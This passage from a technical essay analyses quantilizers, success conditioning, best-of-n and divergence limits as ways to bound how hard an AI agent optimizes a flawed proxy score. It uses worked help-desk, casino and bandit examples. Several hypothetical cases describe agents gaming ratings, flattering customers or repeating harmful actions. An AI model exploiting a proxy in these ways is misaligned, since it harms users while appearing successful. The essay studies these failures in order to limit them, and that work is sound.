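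(average score under Q) − KL(Q‖b)/β = (ln Z)/β − KL(Q‖Q*)/β

Training maximizes the left side. On the right, ln Z does not depend on Q, and the KL divergence is zero when Q = Q* and positive otherwise, so the maximum is at Q = Q*.

To see why Marks is more nervous about this method, suppose that a fault in the help desk's rating form gives a score of 30 to a useless reply that staff send once in a million cases. With β = 1, exponential reweighting sends that reply 99.99% of the time. The 10% quantilizer sends it once in 100,000 cases, whether the form records 30 or 3,000.

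Kolb's proposal includes both rules as limiting cases. It replaces the yes-or-no condition with a smooth S-shaped curve in the score, which grows exponentially well below the threshold and levels off above it. If the curve becomes a sharp step, the result is a quantilizer. If the threshold moves far above every attainable score, only the exponential part remains, which gives exponential reweighting. Kolb suggests running a standard reinforcement learning algorithm with the return smoothly capped at the threshold. The cap protects the quantilizer from the faulty form, since a score of 30 gets no more credit than one that just qualifies.

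This also gives some support to a common argument for conditioning over reinforcement learning on human ratings. Reinforcement learning pushes a model toward the highest rating available, even if that means exploiting the raters' biases. If the user instead asks for a high rating that people regularly earn, the model samples from the ways in which people earned it, and should exploit the raters less. The rating has to be one that people regularly earn because the 1/q limit is too loose to help much when q is tiny. Even with a larger q, conditioning doesn't prevent the model from using tricks that are common among people. If a third of highly rated replies flatter the customer, a third of the model's replies will too.

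### Asking for an exact score or a band

When a user enters a target return x into Chen and colleagues' network, the network conditions on a return equal to x rather than at least x. This excludes everything that scores higher, including any trick that earns the very highest returns. A user could also exclude the top by asking for a range, such as behaviour between the 85th and 95th percentiles.

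At the help desk this works very well. "Score equals 9" leaves only the repair with a phone call to confirm, which has a true reward of 9, while the best result from any "at least" threshold was 7.65. But it works because the one bad action happens to score 10. The kept fraction is 4% for "equals 9", down from 6% for "at least 9", so the ceiling on the boost rises from 16.7 to 25. Suppose that the phone call is the harmful action instead, with a hidden harm of 3.75, which keeps the archive's average harm at 0.15. The expected harm is then 3.75 for "equals 9", 2.5 for "at least 9", and 0.75 for "at least 8".

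The percentile band has the same weakness. "At least the 85th percentile" keeps 15% of behaviour and allows a boost of 6.7. Removing the top 5% leaves 10% of behaviour and raises the allowed boost to 10. If scores follow a normal distribution, the band also has a lower average score, at 1.30 standard deviations above the base average, compared with 1.55 for "at least the 85th percentile" and 1.75 for the top 10%. So a designer who knows nothing about where the proxy's errors lie should use the simple threshold at the 85th percentile instead of the band, because it has both a higher average score and a better guarantee.

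The band makes sense if the designer has reason to think that errors gather at the extreme top, or that the proxy gets worse faster as scores rise. But the band can be too narrow. A designer who is confident that 99th-percentile actions are fine might always take the single action at that percentile. The boost would then be one divided by that action's base probability, which could be enormous.

Asking for an exact but unremarkable score is also a stronger request than it looks. "Score equals 5" keeps only the replies that link to the manual, which are 16% of the total, and so multiplies any hidden harm they do by 6.25. If scores are continuous, the share of behaviour with exactly a given score is zero, and the bound disappears. A user who wants the guarantee should therefore ask for a range of scores and know how much base behaviour falls inside it.

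Knowledge of the proxy can also help set how wide that range is. *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* proposes setting q from a generalization bound, an estimate of how far the agent's learned utility function might be from the true one, so that the agent optimizes less in unfamiliar situations. This could recover some of the performance lost by using a constant q everywhere, provided the error estimate is reliable where the proxy is not.

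### Measuring how hard a request selects

Three numbers measure how far a method moves behaviour away from the base distribution. Each is based on the *boost* of an action, which is the action's new probability divided by its base probability.

- The largest boost is the highest factor by which any action becomes likelier.
- KL divergence is the average of the natural logarithm of the boost, taken over the new behaviour. Its unit is the nat.
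- Chi-squared divergence is the average boost over the new behaviour, minus 1.

A quantilizer without ties gives every action it can choose the same boost, 1/q, so the KL divergence is ln(1/q) and the chi-squared divergence is 1/q − 1.

Best-of-n needs a little more work. Let u be an action's rank in base behaviour, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, and suppose there are no ties. The best of n draws ranks below u only if all n draws do, which has probability uⁿ. The boost of an action at rank u is the rate at which this probability grows, n × uⁿ⁻¹. At the very top this equals n. The KL divergence is the average of ln n + (n − 1) × ln u over the winning draws, and for the best of n draws the average of ln u is −1/n. So:

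KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The average boost is the integral of (n × uⁿ⁻¹)² from 0 to 1, which equals n²/(2n − 1). Subtracting 1 gives:

chi-squared = n²/(2n − 1) − 1

Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, gives the same quantity in the form (n − 1)²/(2n − 1).

The table compares the methods, and its last column is for normally distributed scores. Exponential reweighting just shifts a normal distribution up by β standard deviations, so the KL divergence is β²/2 and the chi-squared divergence is e^(β²) − 1. The table uses the β that gives the same average gain as the quantilizer.

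| Method | Largest boost | KL (nats) | Chi-squared | Average gain (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 10 | 2.30 | 9 | 1.75 |
| Best of 10 | 10 | 1.40 | 4.26 | 1.54 |
| Exponential, same gain as top 10% | No limit | 1.54 | 20.8 | 1.75 |
| Top 1% | 100 | 4.61 | 99 | 2.67 |
| Best of 100 | 100 | 3.62 | 49.3 | 2.51 |
| Exponential, same gain as top 1% | No limit | 3.55 | About 1,200 | 2.67 |
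| Top 0.1% | 1,000 | 6.91 | 999 | 3.37 |
| Best of 1,000 | 1,000 | 5.91 | 499 | 3.24 |

Going from the top 10% to the top 1% raises the score by 0.91 standard deviations, and going on to the top 0.1% raises it by another 0.70. But each step multiplies both the boost and the upper limit on hidden harm by ten.

Best-of-n has the same worst-case boost as a quantilizer with q = 1/n, and so the same 1/q guarantee, but it selects less strongly because sometimes all n draws are mediocre. In the help desk example, the best of ten draws scores 7 or less about 11% of the time, while the 10% quantilizer never does. Best-of-10 has an average score of 8.51 and an average hidden cost of 1.37, compared with 8.80 and 1.50 for the quantilizer.

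For language models, the best-of-n formulas are upper limits. They are exact only when the scores have a continuous range, but Mroueh notes that earlier researchers had often treated the KL formula as exact. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) compares the formula with the exact divergence in small examples, where the exact divergence stops growing as n increases. The same happens with the help desk, because best-of-n converges on the two replies that score 10, which together have 2% of the base probability. If it breaks ties at random, its KL divergence can never exceed ln 50, or 3.91, but the formula exceeds that at n = 135 and keeps rising.

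Exponential reweighting has no boost limit that a designer can fix in advance, even when its KL divergence is small, because the boost depends on how high the scores go. In the table, it achieves the quantilizer's gain with a third less KL. This is expected because it gives the highest average score for a given KL. Mroueh proves that if the tails of the score distribution are no heavier than a normal distribution's, no method can gain more than √(2 × KL) standard deviations. Exponential reweighting of a normal distribution reaches this limit exactly.

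KL divergence can miss large boosts to rare, dangerous actions because it averages the logarithm of the boost. Suppose an agent behaves normally 99% of the time and uses the remaining 1% for a trick that appears once in a million cases of ordinary behaviour. Its KL divergence is 0.08 nats, far below any row of the table, but its chi-squared divergence is 100 and its largest boost is 10,000. Limiting KL divergence therefore does little to restrict rare actions. At the help desk, exponential reweighting with β = 1 averages 8.59, less than the 10% quantilizer, yet it makes the false promise 7.8% of the time, compared with the quantilizer's 5%.

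### The guidance weight

The second setting that Amin and colleagues kept moderate in their robots comes from diffusion models, which generate images or robot movements by removing noise from a random start in many small steps. In *classifier-free guidance*, the developers hide the condition in a random share of the training examples, so that one network learns to predict both with and without it. At each step of generation, the program takes the unconditioned prediction and adds w times the difference between the conditioned and unconditioned predictions. The *guidance weight* w is a number that the user can change without retraining. In theory the result follows this distribution:

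Q(a) is proportional to b(a) × P(E | a)^w

With w = 0 this is the base distribution, and with w = 1 it is ordinary success conditioning. If the condition is a yes-or-no function of the action, raising w above 1 leaves the quantilizer unchanged, because 0 and 1 stay the same when raised to any positive power.

The weight has an effect when the condition is uncertain. Suppose the help desk has only two replies, a repair that satisfies the customer 90% of the time and a link to the manual that does so 30% of the time. Staff send the repair in 10% of cases and the link in 90%, so 36% of all cases end well. Conditioning on a satisfied customer raises the repair's share to 25%, and using w = 3 raises it to 75%. The latter is 7.5 times the original share, whereas conditioning alone can raise a reply's share by a factor of at most 1/0.36, or about 2.8. A guidance weight above 1 can therefore break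 the guarantee that the kept fraction provides. The weighted distribution is a form of exponential reweighting, with the logarithm of the success probability as the score and w in place of β.

*Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator* (Frans, Park and colleagues, 2025) proves that the result is at least as good as the base policy for any w of zero or more, provided that P(E | a) never decreases as the action's true advantage rises. In tests on 24 simulated tasks, where an agent had to reach a goal such as a place in a maze, w = 3 gave a higher average success rate than w = 1 on 17 tasks and a lower one on three. Many differences were small compared with the variation between training runs, but some were large. Success rose from 4% to 30% in one giant maze and from 13% to 37% in a task of moving a cube using camera images. These tests show that stronger guidance can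 improve performance, but they provide little evidence about hidden harm, since reaching the goal was both the condition and what the researchers wanted.

Frans and colleagues also tried a yes-or-no condition, "the advantage is at least zero", for which w should make no difference. In practice, changing w still improved results. A likely reason is that the program applies the weight at every step of noise removal. Halfway through, the action is still too noisy to determine whether it will meet the condition, so the weight amplifies the network's uncertain estimate. A designer who relies on the identity therefore can't assume that a high weight is harmless just because the label is yes-or-no.

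For this reason the threshold is the better control for safety. A designer who tightens it can work out the new q and, from that, the new upper limit on hidden harm. There is no comparable way to work out the effect of a weight of 3. Amin and colleagues also had a practical reason to rely on the threshold, because the weight would have had no effect on the part of their robot model that generates its output token by token. The fleet baseline used a weight of 1, which is plain conditioning.

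*Meituan-Robotics-0* combines its 70th-percentile threshold with a different kind of guidance. The robot's program generates one complete movement without the condition and one with it, starting both from the same noise, and then combines the two. This differs from sampling from the formula above. If one movement goes to the left of a cup and the other to the right, a blend of the two may hit the cup, which neither the base policy nor the conditioned policy would do. The shared noise makes such a conflict less likely, but the 1/q bound doesn't cover the combined movement, because the bound applies only to actions that the model draws from the base distribution.

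## Success conditioning as a limited policy improvement

The 1/q bound limits the harm that conditioning can do, but it doesn't show that conditioning is a good way to improve an agent. Russo gives the best theoretical reason to think it is, by proving that success conditioning, which means keeping the successful runs and imitating them, exactly solves an optimization problem. Among all policies within a certain chi-squared divergence of the base policy, it makes the largest improvement, to a first approximation. The data and the definition of success determine this limit, so nobody has to choose it.

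### Action-influence

For a given state, let V be the base policy's chance of success and Q(a) its chance of success if it takes action a now and then carries on as usual. In these terms, the Bayes' rule formula for a conditioned predictor becomes:

π₊(a) = π₀(a) × Q(a)/V

where π₀ is the base policy, so each action's boost is Q(a)/V.

If every action works about equally well, all the boosts are close to 1 and the policy hardly changes. Russo measures the differences between actions with *action-influence*, which is the squared coefficient of variation of the success rates (their standard deviation divided by their mean, squared):

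I = Var(Q)/V²

The variance is over the actions that the base policy would choose. The main result is that three quantities are exactly equal at every state:

- the relative improvement in the chance of success from choosing this one action with π₊
- the chi-squared divergence of π₊ from the base policy
- the action-influence

The two-reply help desk, where the repair satisfies 90% of customers and the link 30%, illustrates the equality. Conditioning raises the repair's share from 10% to 25%, which lifts the success rate from 36% to 45%, a relative improvement of 0.25. The chi-squared divergence is 0.15²/0.1 + 0.15²/0.9, which is also 0.25. The variance of the success rates, 0.0324, divided by 0.36² is 0.25 as well.

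For one decision, the new success rate is the average of Q under π₊, which equals the base average of Q² divided by V. Subtracting V gives Var(Q)/V, and dividing by V gives the relative improvement, Var(Q)/V². The chi-squared divergence is the variance of the boost under the base policy. The boost is Q/V, so its variance is also Var(Q)/V², and the divergence equals the relative improvement.

When a run has several decisions, the identity gives the gain from changing one of them and keeping the rest fixed. The full gain is at least as large, because the later decisions improve too. For example, a job might have two steps that must both work. At each step, the agent is careful half the time and hasty the other half, and the step works 90% of the time when the agent is careful and 50% when it is hasty. The job succeeds 49% of the time, and the action-influence is 0.082 at each step. Conditioning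 on success raises the job's success rate to 57.3%, a relative gain of 17%.

Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (*Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*, 2022) had already derived the same formula for this update, along with an improvement guarantee for a single goal. Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (*Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum*, 2021) showed that the update never lowers the expected reward, and raises it wherever the actions differ in value. Russo added the exact size of the gain and the optimization problem that the update solves.

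### Two nearly equal arms

Russo's example of failure is a two-armed bandit, a one-step choice between two options with uncertain payoffs. Arm 1 succeeds with probability 0.495 and arm 2 with probability 0.505. The base policy picks each arm half the time and succeeds half the time. Among its successes, 49.5% came from arm 1 and 50.5% from arm 2, so the conditioned policy picks the arms with those probabilities. Its success rate is 0.495² + 0.505² = 0.50005.

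Always pulling arm 2 would give 0.505, so conditioning closes only 1% of the gap. Given enough data, anyone could find the better arm by comparing the two averages. The action-influence is (0.005/0.5)², or 0.0001, which matches the relative improvement.

The result is very different when the action alone decides success, as it does for a quantilizer. Then Q is 1 for the share q of base behaviour that meets the condition and 0 for the rest. The mean is q and the variance is q(1 − q), so:

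I = q(1 − q)/q² = 1/q − 1

This is the quantilizer's chi-squared divergence and also the relative improvement, since the share of behaviour that meets the condition rises from q to 100%. If q is one half, the action-influence is 1, which is 10,000 times the bandit's, yet filtering the data would discard half the runs in both cases. The kept fraction therefore only sets an upper limit on how strongly a condition selects (action-influence cannot exceed 1/V − 1). The more luck decides the outcome, the further the action-influence falls below that limit.

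Russo calls success conditioning conservative, and the bandit fits that description, but the term means only that the policy never moves further than the success rate improves. An operator who conditions on the best 1% of behaviour gets an action-influence of 99, and the policy moves a long way. Making success rarer increases both the policy change and the improvement in the success rate.

### The problem that conditioning solves

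For a single decision, π₊ has the highest chance of success of any policy whose chi-squared divergence from the base policy is at most I. Any policy's relative gain equals the average, under the base policy, of (boost − 1) × (Q/V − 1). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this average is at most √(chi-squared) × √I. The gain is therefore at most I when chi-squared is at most I, and by the identity, π₊ gains exactly I.

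For longer runs, success conditioning maximizes a first-order estimate of the gain, which ignores that a new policy also reaches different states. The limit on divergence is an average over the states that successful runs visit. This makes success conditioning a *trust-region* method, which keeps each new policy close enough to the old one for the estimate to remain reliable. TRPO and PPO, two widely used reinforcement learning algorithms, belong to the same family, but their users choose how far the policy may move.

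The theorem is less selective than it sounds. The inequality holds for any limit, not just I, and the policy

π₀(a) × (1 + c × (Q(a)/V − 1))

is optimal for the limit c² × I, as long as no probability becomes negative. Its relative gain is c × I. Success conditioning is the case c = 1. In the bandit, c = 100 means always pulling arm 2, which is the best possible policy and has a chi-squared divergence of only 1. So the theorem shows that conditioning moves the policy in the best direction, but not that it moves it by the right amount.

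The guidance weight of Frans and colleagues lets the operator choose how strongly to condition. In the two-reply help desk example, a weight of 3 gives about 4.3 times the relative gain of plain conditioning, but about 19 times the chi-squared divergence. With plain conditioning, the operator can only change the definition of success.

The identity is useful because, before deployment, we can measure how far the policy has moved but not how much it has improved. Russo suggests running the base and conditioned models over successful runs kept out of training and comparing the probabilities they give every action at each step. Totalling this comparison over each run and averaging across runs estimates the chi-squared movement, which equals the first-order relative gain. If the estimate is close to zero, deployment will change little. When luck matters, this measures optimization pressure better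 than the kept fraction does, though Russo leaves open how well it works in large-scale training, where errors in the trained model would probably inflate the estimate.

### Rare actions under chi-squared and KL

Russo compares the divergences using a base policy that takes two actions 49% of the time each and a third 2% of the time. Moving all the probability to one of the common actions gives a chi-squared divergence of 1.04, while moving it all to the rare one gives 49. The KL divergences are much closer, at 0.71 and 3.91. TRPO uses KL with its arguments swapped, which becomes infinite if the new policy gives zero probability to any action the base policy takes. A chi-squared limit allows a policy to stop doing most of what the base policy did, provided it concentrates on something the base policy did often.

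Suppose now that an action has a small base probability δ, and a policy raises it to p. This action alone adds (p − δ)²/δ to the chi-squared divergence. Under a limit of ε, therefore:

p ≤ δ + √(εδ)

Suppose an action has probability δ under the original policy and p under the new one, and the divergence between the policies is limited to ε. Under a χ² limit, the highest allowed p shrinks in proportion to √δ as δ shrinks. Under a KL limit, the main term in the divergence is p × ln(p/δ), so p can be as high as roughly ε/ln(1/δ). Because the logarithm grows so slowly, even an extremely rare action can become common.

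The table shows the largest share a policy could give to a rare action under three limits, each set to the value the 10% quantilizer reaches.

| Base probability | Largest boost of 10 | Chi-squared of 9 | KL of 2.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10% | 31% | 64% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 3.0% | 32% |
| 1 in a million | 0.001% | 0.30% | 20% |

A KL limit thus lets a policy take an action in a fifth of its decisions even if the base policy took it only once in a million. The chi-squared limit reduces this to 0.3%, which is still 3,000 times the base rate. Success conditioning never reaches these chi-squared figures because no boost exceeds 1/V, and this cap is the strongest of the three protections.

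*Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2012) shows that KL divergence, the logarithm of 1 plus chi-squared, and the logarithm of the largest boost belong to one family of divergences, and that each is at least as large as the one before it. A limit on the largest boost therefore also limits the other two, but a limit on KL divergence limits neither of the others. For a quantilizer without ties, all three equal ln(1/q).

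Researchers who train models with explicit penalties have also argued for replacing KL with chi-squared. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and Xie, 2024) shows that a KL penalty is too weak to prevent overfitting when a language model learns from a fixed set of human preferences. Switching to their chi-squared version takes a one-line change to a standard training method.

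Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, tested chi-squared and KL penalties on five tasks with flawed rewards, including traffic control and insulin dosing. With each penalty at its best strength, chi-squared gave the highest true reward on four tasks and KL on one, a pandemic simulation. Some of the margins were small. For a language model trained on a learned reward, having a penalty mattered much more than which one was used. With a larger reward model standing in for the true reward, chi-squared scored 16.94 and KL 16.81, against 16.37 for the base policy and 9.16 with no penalty.

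### Graded results and faithful labels

Russo's theorem requires a yes-or-no success, but many results are graded. To keep the guarantee, a designer can scale each result to a score between 0 and 1 and label the run a success with probability equal to that score. A run that scores 0.7 is labeled a success with 70% probability, and the label then stays fixed. Eysenbach and colleagues used the same method. The average label equals the average score under any policy, so a policy that raises the chance of success raises the average score by the same amount. We can call these labels faithful because they leave the goal unchanged.

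At the ten-action help desk, a reply rated 7 out of 10 counts as a success 70% of the time. Conditioning on success then multiplies each reply's probability by its rating divided by 5.48, the average rating. The false promise rises from 0.5% of replies to 0.91%, and no reply's probability can rise by more than a factor of 1.82. However, the average rating rises only from 5.48 to 6.17, compared with 8.40 under the condition "score at least 8".

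The gain also depends on the lowest rating the scale allows. If the form allowed ratings down to −10 but nobody gave one below 3, the same procedure would raise the average only to 5.72. Štrupl and colleagues note a related inconvenience: a designer who rescales rewards linearly to make them positive must know a lower bound for them. They also show that rescaling rewards exponentially instead, which earlier researchers had thought harmless, can change which policy is best.

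*On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* (Brun and Sun, 2026) proves that expected reward never falls when a designer multiplies each action's probability by its expected total reward and rescales the probabilities to sum to one. This holds even if rewards arrive throughout the run, so random labels are not strictly necessary.

### Where the guarantee stops

The guarantee is for exact conditioning. Russo proves that a trained model's success rate differs from the exactly conditioned policy's by at most √(MΔ/2). Δ is the model's excess prediction loss on successful runs, summed over the whole run. M is the largest factor by which the new policy visits a state more often than the successful runs did. It equals 1 for text generation, where the next state is the text with one more token. In the bandit, the exact gain is 0.00005, so the bound rules out a drop in success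 rate only if Δ is below 5 × 10⁻⁹. When a method hardly changes the policy, small training errors can easily outweigh its gain.

The improvement is also relative to the policy that produced the data, which may be worse than the one already in use. Suppose that tool A leads to outcome 1 60% of the time and outcome 2 40% of the time, and tool B does the reverse. An agent that already uses the right tool for each request gets the requested outcome 60% of the time. If a designer pools its runs, labels each with the outcome it reached and trains a new agent on them, 60% of the runs that ended in outcome 1 will have used tool A. The new agent uses A only 60% of the time when asked for outcome 1, and succeeds 52% of the time. This is better than the 50% success rate in the pooled data but 13% lower than the original agent's rate. Eysenbach and colleagues found a similar loss in their own two-goal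 example, and proved that repeating the procedure can make an agent steadily worse.

Repeating success conditioning with one fixed goal improves the policy further, but it also removes the limit on how far the policy moves. Brun and Sun prove that repeated success conditioning approaches the best policy that uses only actions the original policy sometimes took. In the bandit, each round multiplies the odds of choosing the better arm by about 1.02, so the agent chooses it 99% of the time after 230 rounds. Brun and Sun suggest that this slowness can be an advantage because it avoids drastic changes in behaviour. Even so, the final policy is close to a maximizer.

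The most serious limitation for safety is that the theorem treats the success label as the true goal. In the help desk example, the condition "score equals 10" has an action-influence of 49. Conditioning on it raises the share of replies that score 10 from 2% to 100%, which matches the identity exactly, but lowers the average true reward from 5.33 to 2.50.

A chi-squared limit can still provide some protection when the label is a proxy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound that uses r, the correlation between proxy and true reward under the base policy:

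true gain/σ_true ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain/σ_proxy − √((1 − r²) × chi-squared))

Each σ is a standard deviation under the base policy. Hidden cost may be negative here, unlike in the quantilizer's guarantee. At the help desk, r is 0.61. The bound guarantees a true gain of at least 0.32 for "score at least 7", but allows a loss of up to 0.37 for "at least 8" and up to 14 for "equals 10". However, r is as hard to estimate from samples as the average hidden cost is. A manager who checks 100 replies will probably see no false promise and conclude that r is 1, which makes the penalty term zero.

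Russo also gives an exact formula for how much a proxy label helps or hurts at a single decision, compared with faithful labels drawn from the true reward:

gain with proxy/gain with faithful labels = √(proxy's action-influence/faithful action-influence) × correlation

Both gains are in true reward, and the correlation is between the two labels' success rates across actions. At the help desk, faithful labels based on the true reward (scaled from its range of −20 to 10) raise the average only from 5.33 to 5.60, because the one very bad outcome stretches the scale so much that the other replies look alike. For "score at least 8", the square root is 19.3 and the correlation is 0.442, so the proxy's gain is 8.5 times the faithful gain. For "score equals 10", the square root rises to 67.5 but the correlation falls to −0.154, so the proxy produces a loss 10.4 times as large as the faithful gain.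 A stricter condition multiplies whatever agreement or disagreement remains between the proxy and the goal. Russo finds that this can turn a gain into a loss even when the proxy is a high threshold on the true result, if that result depends partly on luck.

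## Conditioning on results that depend partly on luck

A good result can come from a good decision or from luck, and the result alone does not show which. A predictor that conditions on a high result imitates every run that reached it, including those that did so by chance. As Russo puts it, the new policy imitates the actions in those runs but "cannot re-create the luck". This can happen even when the score measures exactly what the designers want.

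When results depend partly on luck, conditioning is also no longer equivalent to quantilization, because it weights each action by its chance of meeting the condition. The action with the best chance of a very high score is often one whose scores vary widely and have a poor average.

### Asking a gambler for a big win

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) drew attention to the problem in *You Can't Count on Luck*. In their gambling task, a Decision Transformer asked for a high return picks risky gambles over a safe action that is better on average. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the model makes the same mistake even with infinite data.

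Some invented figures show why. Suppose a casino offers three bets, and the recorded players chose each of them a third of the time.

| Bet | Possible results | Average | Share if the user asks for 10 | Share if the user asks for 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large gamble | +10 or −20, equally likely | −5 | 100% | 0 |
| Small gamble | +2 or −8, equally likely | −3 | 0 | 33% |
| Safe bet | Always +2 | +2 | 0 | 67% |

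If a user asks for 10, the model chooses the large gamble every time, and the user loses 5 on average. A user who asks for 2 gets only 0.33 on average, because a third of the runs that ended with 2 were lucky small gambles. No target return makes the model choose the safe bet every time. A quantilizer that ranked the bets by average return and kept the best third would always choose the safe bet.

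Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) give a starker case in *Dichotomy of Control*. One action gives a reward of 100 with 1% probability, and the other always gives 10. A model asked for 100 takes the first action and gets an average return of 1. They call such a policy *inconsistent*, because the return it achieves is far from the one the user requested.

### When a target return is reachable

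Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, worked out when asking for a return does lead to the best policy. They consider runs of H steps with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, and they assume three things:

- From every starting state, the base policy reaches the target return with a probability of at least α.
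- Each action has one usual reward and one usual next state, and departs from them with a probability of at most ε.
- The target falls by the amount of each reward received, as in the procedure of Chen and colleagues.

The average return then falls short of the target by at most:

ε × (1/α + 2) × H²

If nothing is random (ε = 0) and the user asks for the best achievable return, the model acts optimally. With some randomness, the guarantee weakens quickly as the task gets longer. With ε at 1% and α at 10%, the shortfall in a one-step task is at most 0.12, but in a ten-step task the bound is 12, which is more than the highest possible return and so guarantees nothing.

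Even a little randomness can make conditioning on high returns fail badly. In one of their examples, with ε at 1%, one action always pays 0.99 and the other pays 1 once in a hundred times and otherwise nothing. A model asked for 1 always takes the second action and earns 0.01 on average. Asking for 0.99 would solve the problem, but in another example no request does. Suppose one action wins 90% of the time and the other 10%, and the base policy takes the better one in only 10% of cases. Each action then produces half of the wins, so a model asked for a win chooses between them at random. It wins 50% of the time, which is much better than the base policy's 18% but well short of 90%. Yang and colleagues ran this bandit with 1,000 samples. An agent trained to imitate only the winning runs also chose between the actions at random, as the conditioned agent did.

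The first assumption can fail even when the environment has no randomness, because the base policy's own choices are random. Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe a task in which the better of two opening moves leads to richer rewards, but the base policy rarely collects them. A moderate total of 3 points is about 16 times as likely after the worse move, so asking for 3 points favours that move. Only asking for more than H/2 favours the better one. In a 20-step run, the base policy scores that much at most once in 20 billion runs, so a request strict enough to favour the better move has a 1/q limit of at least 20 billion, which is too loose to offer any protection.

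They found the same effect in a simulation where the data came from a point drifting at random across a plane. When a ring of penalties surrounded the goal, the walks that reached the goal tended to spend longer in the ring than at the goal. Models trained on these walks never learned to earn a positive return, whatever target return they were given.

### A hundred arms and a rising threshold

These early papers mostly showed that conditioning fails to find the best policy. Russo asks how strict a condition can be before it makes the policy worse than the one that produced the data. His example is a bandit with 100 arms, each of which gives a random reward between 0 and 1. The base policy pulls every arm equally often. Ninety-nine of the arms average 0.5 but have U-shaped distributions, so their rewards are usually close to 0 or 1. The last arm's reward follows Beta(18, 2), which averages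 0.9 and mostly stays near that value.

Russo gives each of the 99 arms a slightly different U shape. The arithmetic is simpler if they all have the middle one, Beta(0.5, 0.5). The chance that a reward exceeds a threshold t is then:

U-shaped arm: 1 − (2/π) × arcsin(√t)

Good arm: 1 − 19t¹⁸ + 18t¹⁹

At a threshold of 0.8, these chances are 29.5% and 91.7%. The good arm's share after conditioning is 0.917/(0.917 + 99 × 0.295), or 3.0%, three times its original share. At a threshold of 0.99, the chances are 6.4% and 1.5%, and the good arm's share falls to 0.24%. The last column shows the good arm's share under a quantilizer that ranks the arms by average reward and keeps the same fraction.

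| Condition on the reward | Kept fraction q | Good arm's share | Average reward | Good arm's share under the quantilizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1.0% | 0.504 | 1.0% |
| Above 0.8 | 30.1% | 3.0% | 0.512 | 3.3% |
| Above 0.9 | 20.9% | 2.8% | 0.511 | 4.8% |
| Above 0.97 | 11.1% | 1.0% | 0.504 | 9.0% |
| Above 0.99 | 6.3% | 0.24% | 0.501 | 15.8% |

At a threshold of 0.8, conditioning does nearly as well as the quantilizer. The good arm's share peaks at a threshold of about 0.84 and falls back to its starting value at 0.97. Beyond that, the condition mainly selects arms that sometimes yield almost 1, which the reliable arm seldom does.

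Russo's formula for proxy labels explains the turn. The ratio of the gain from proxy labels to the gain from faithful labels equals how much more sharply the proxy separates the actions, multiplied by the proxy's correlation with the actions' true advantages.

Faithful labels raise the good arm's share to 1.8% and the average reward by 0.0031. The condition "above 0.8" separates the arms 2.6 times as sharply and has a correlation of 1, so it gains 2.6 times as much reward. "Above 0.99" separates them about as sharply as faithful labels do (0.97 times), but the correlation is −1 because the arm with the best average succeeds least often. The policy therefore loses almost as much reward as faithful labels gain. The correlation jumps from 1 to −1 here because the 99 arms are identical, whereas it changes gradually with Russo's varied arms.

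The loss is small, though, and so is the change in the policy. The condition "above 0.99" discards 94% of the runs but makes no arm even 1% more likely. Luck does more damage when a few actions are much more volatile than the rest, as in the casino, because the condition mostly selects those actions.

### Why the harm limit can fail over two decisions

The 1/q limit survives luck when there is a single decision, but it can fail over several.

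Suppose a help-desk technician has two chances to fix a fault that only an emergency reset can fix. In the archived records, staff try the reset 10% of the time at each chance. A reset works half the time, and the job ends if it does. Otherwise, the job moves on to the second chance. Resetting twice wipes the customer's data, which does 100 units of harm that the success label doesn't include.

The archive's success rate is 5% at the first chance plus 95% × 5% at the second, or 9.75%, so 1/q is about 10.3. The staff reset twice in 10% × 50% × 10% = 0.5% of jobs. Under the limit, a conditioned agent would do so in at most 5.1%.

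A predictor trained on the successful jobs chooses one action at a time, so Bayes' rule applies to each decision separately:

- At the first chance, a reset leads to eventual success with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.525. The conditioned share of resets is 10% × 0.525/0.0975, or 53.8%.
- At the second chance, a reset succeeds with probability 0.5 and the staff's overall chance is 0.05. The conditioned share is 10% × 0.5/0.05, or 100%.

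The agent resets twice when it tries a reset first, the reset fails, and it tries again. This happens in 53.8% × 50% × 100% = 26.9% of jobs.

| Behaviour | Resets twice | Average harm |
|---|---|---|
| Archive | 0.5% | 0.5 |
| Successful jobs in the archive | 2.6% | 2.6 |
| Most that the 1/q limit would allow | 5.1% | 5.1 |
| Conditioned agent | 26.9% | 26.9 |

The agent resets twice about 54 times as often as the staff did, over five times the limit, so the guarantee about hidden harm fails. Russo's guarantee of improvement still holds, since the agent's success rate rises from 9.75% to 63.5%.

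The successful jobs contain few double resets because, when they began with a reset, it fixed the fault 95% of the time. The agent learns to reset first as often as the technicians in those jobs did, but its resets work only half the time. It therefore faces a failed reset 10.5 times as often as they did, and it has learned that the only way to succeed from there is another reset.

This cannot happen when each action fully determines the next state. Multiplying the boosts at each decision gives the boost of a whole run:

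Q(s₁, a₁)/V(s₁) × Q(s₂, a₂)/V(s₂) × …

As before, V and Q are the base policy's chances of success from a state and after an action taken there. If each action in a given state always leads to the same next state, Q(s₁, a₁) equals V(s₂), so the two cancel, as does every later pair. This leaves the finished run's chance of counting as a success, which is at most 1, divided by V(s₁), which is q. Conditioning therefore makes no run more than 1/q times likelier. In the reset example, Q(s₁, a₁) is 0.525 but the chance of success after a failed reset is only 0.05, so a factor of 10.5 remains.

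The cancellation requires the state to include everything that affects success, which may mean the whole history. It allows luck at the very end. For example, if a human rater's mood decides whether a finished answer counts as a success, the limit still holds because that luck cannot change which decisions the model faces.

This problem therefore does not affect a language model writing an answer, since each token extends the text, but it does affect an agent that searches the web, operates a robot or negotiates with a customer, because the same action can have different consequences. A user can restore the limit for text by generating several complete drafts and discarding the bad ones, but the help desk cannot undo a reset that has already wiped a customer's data.

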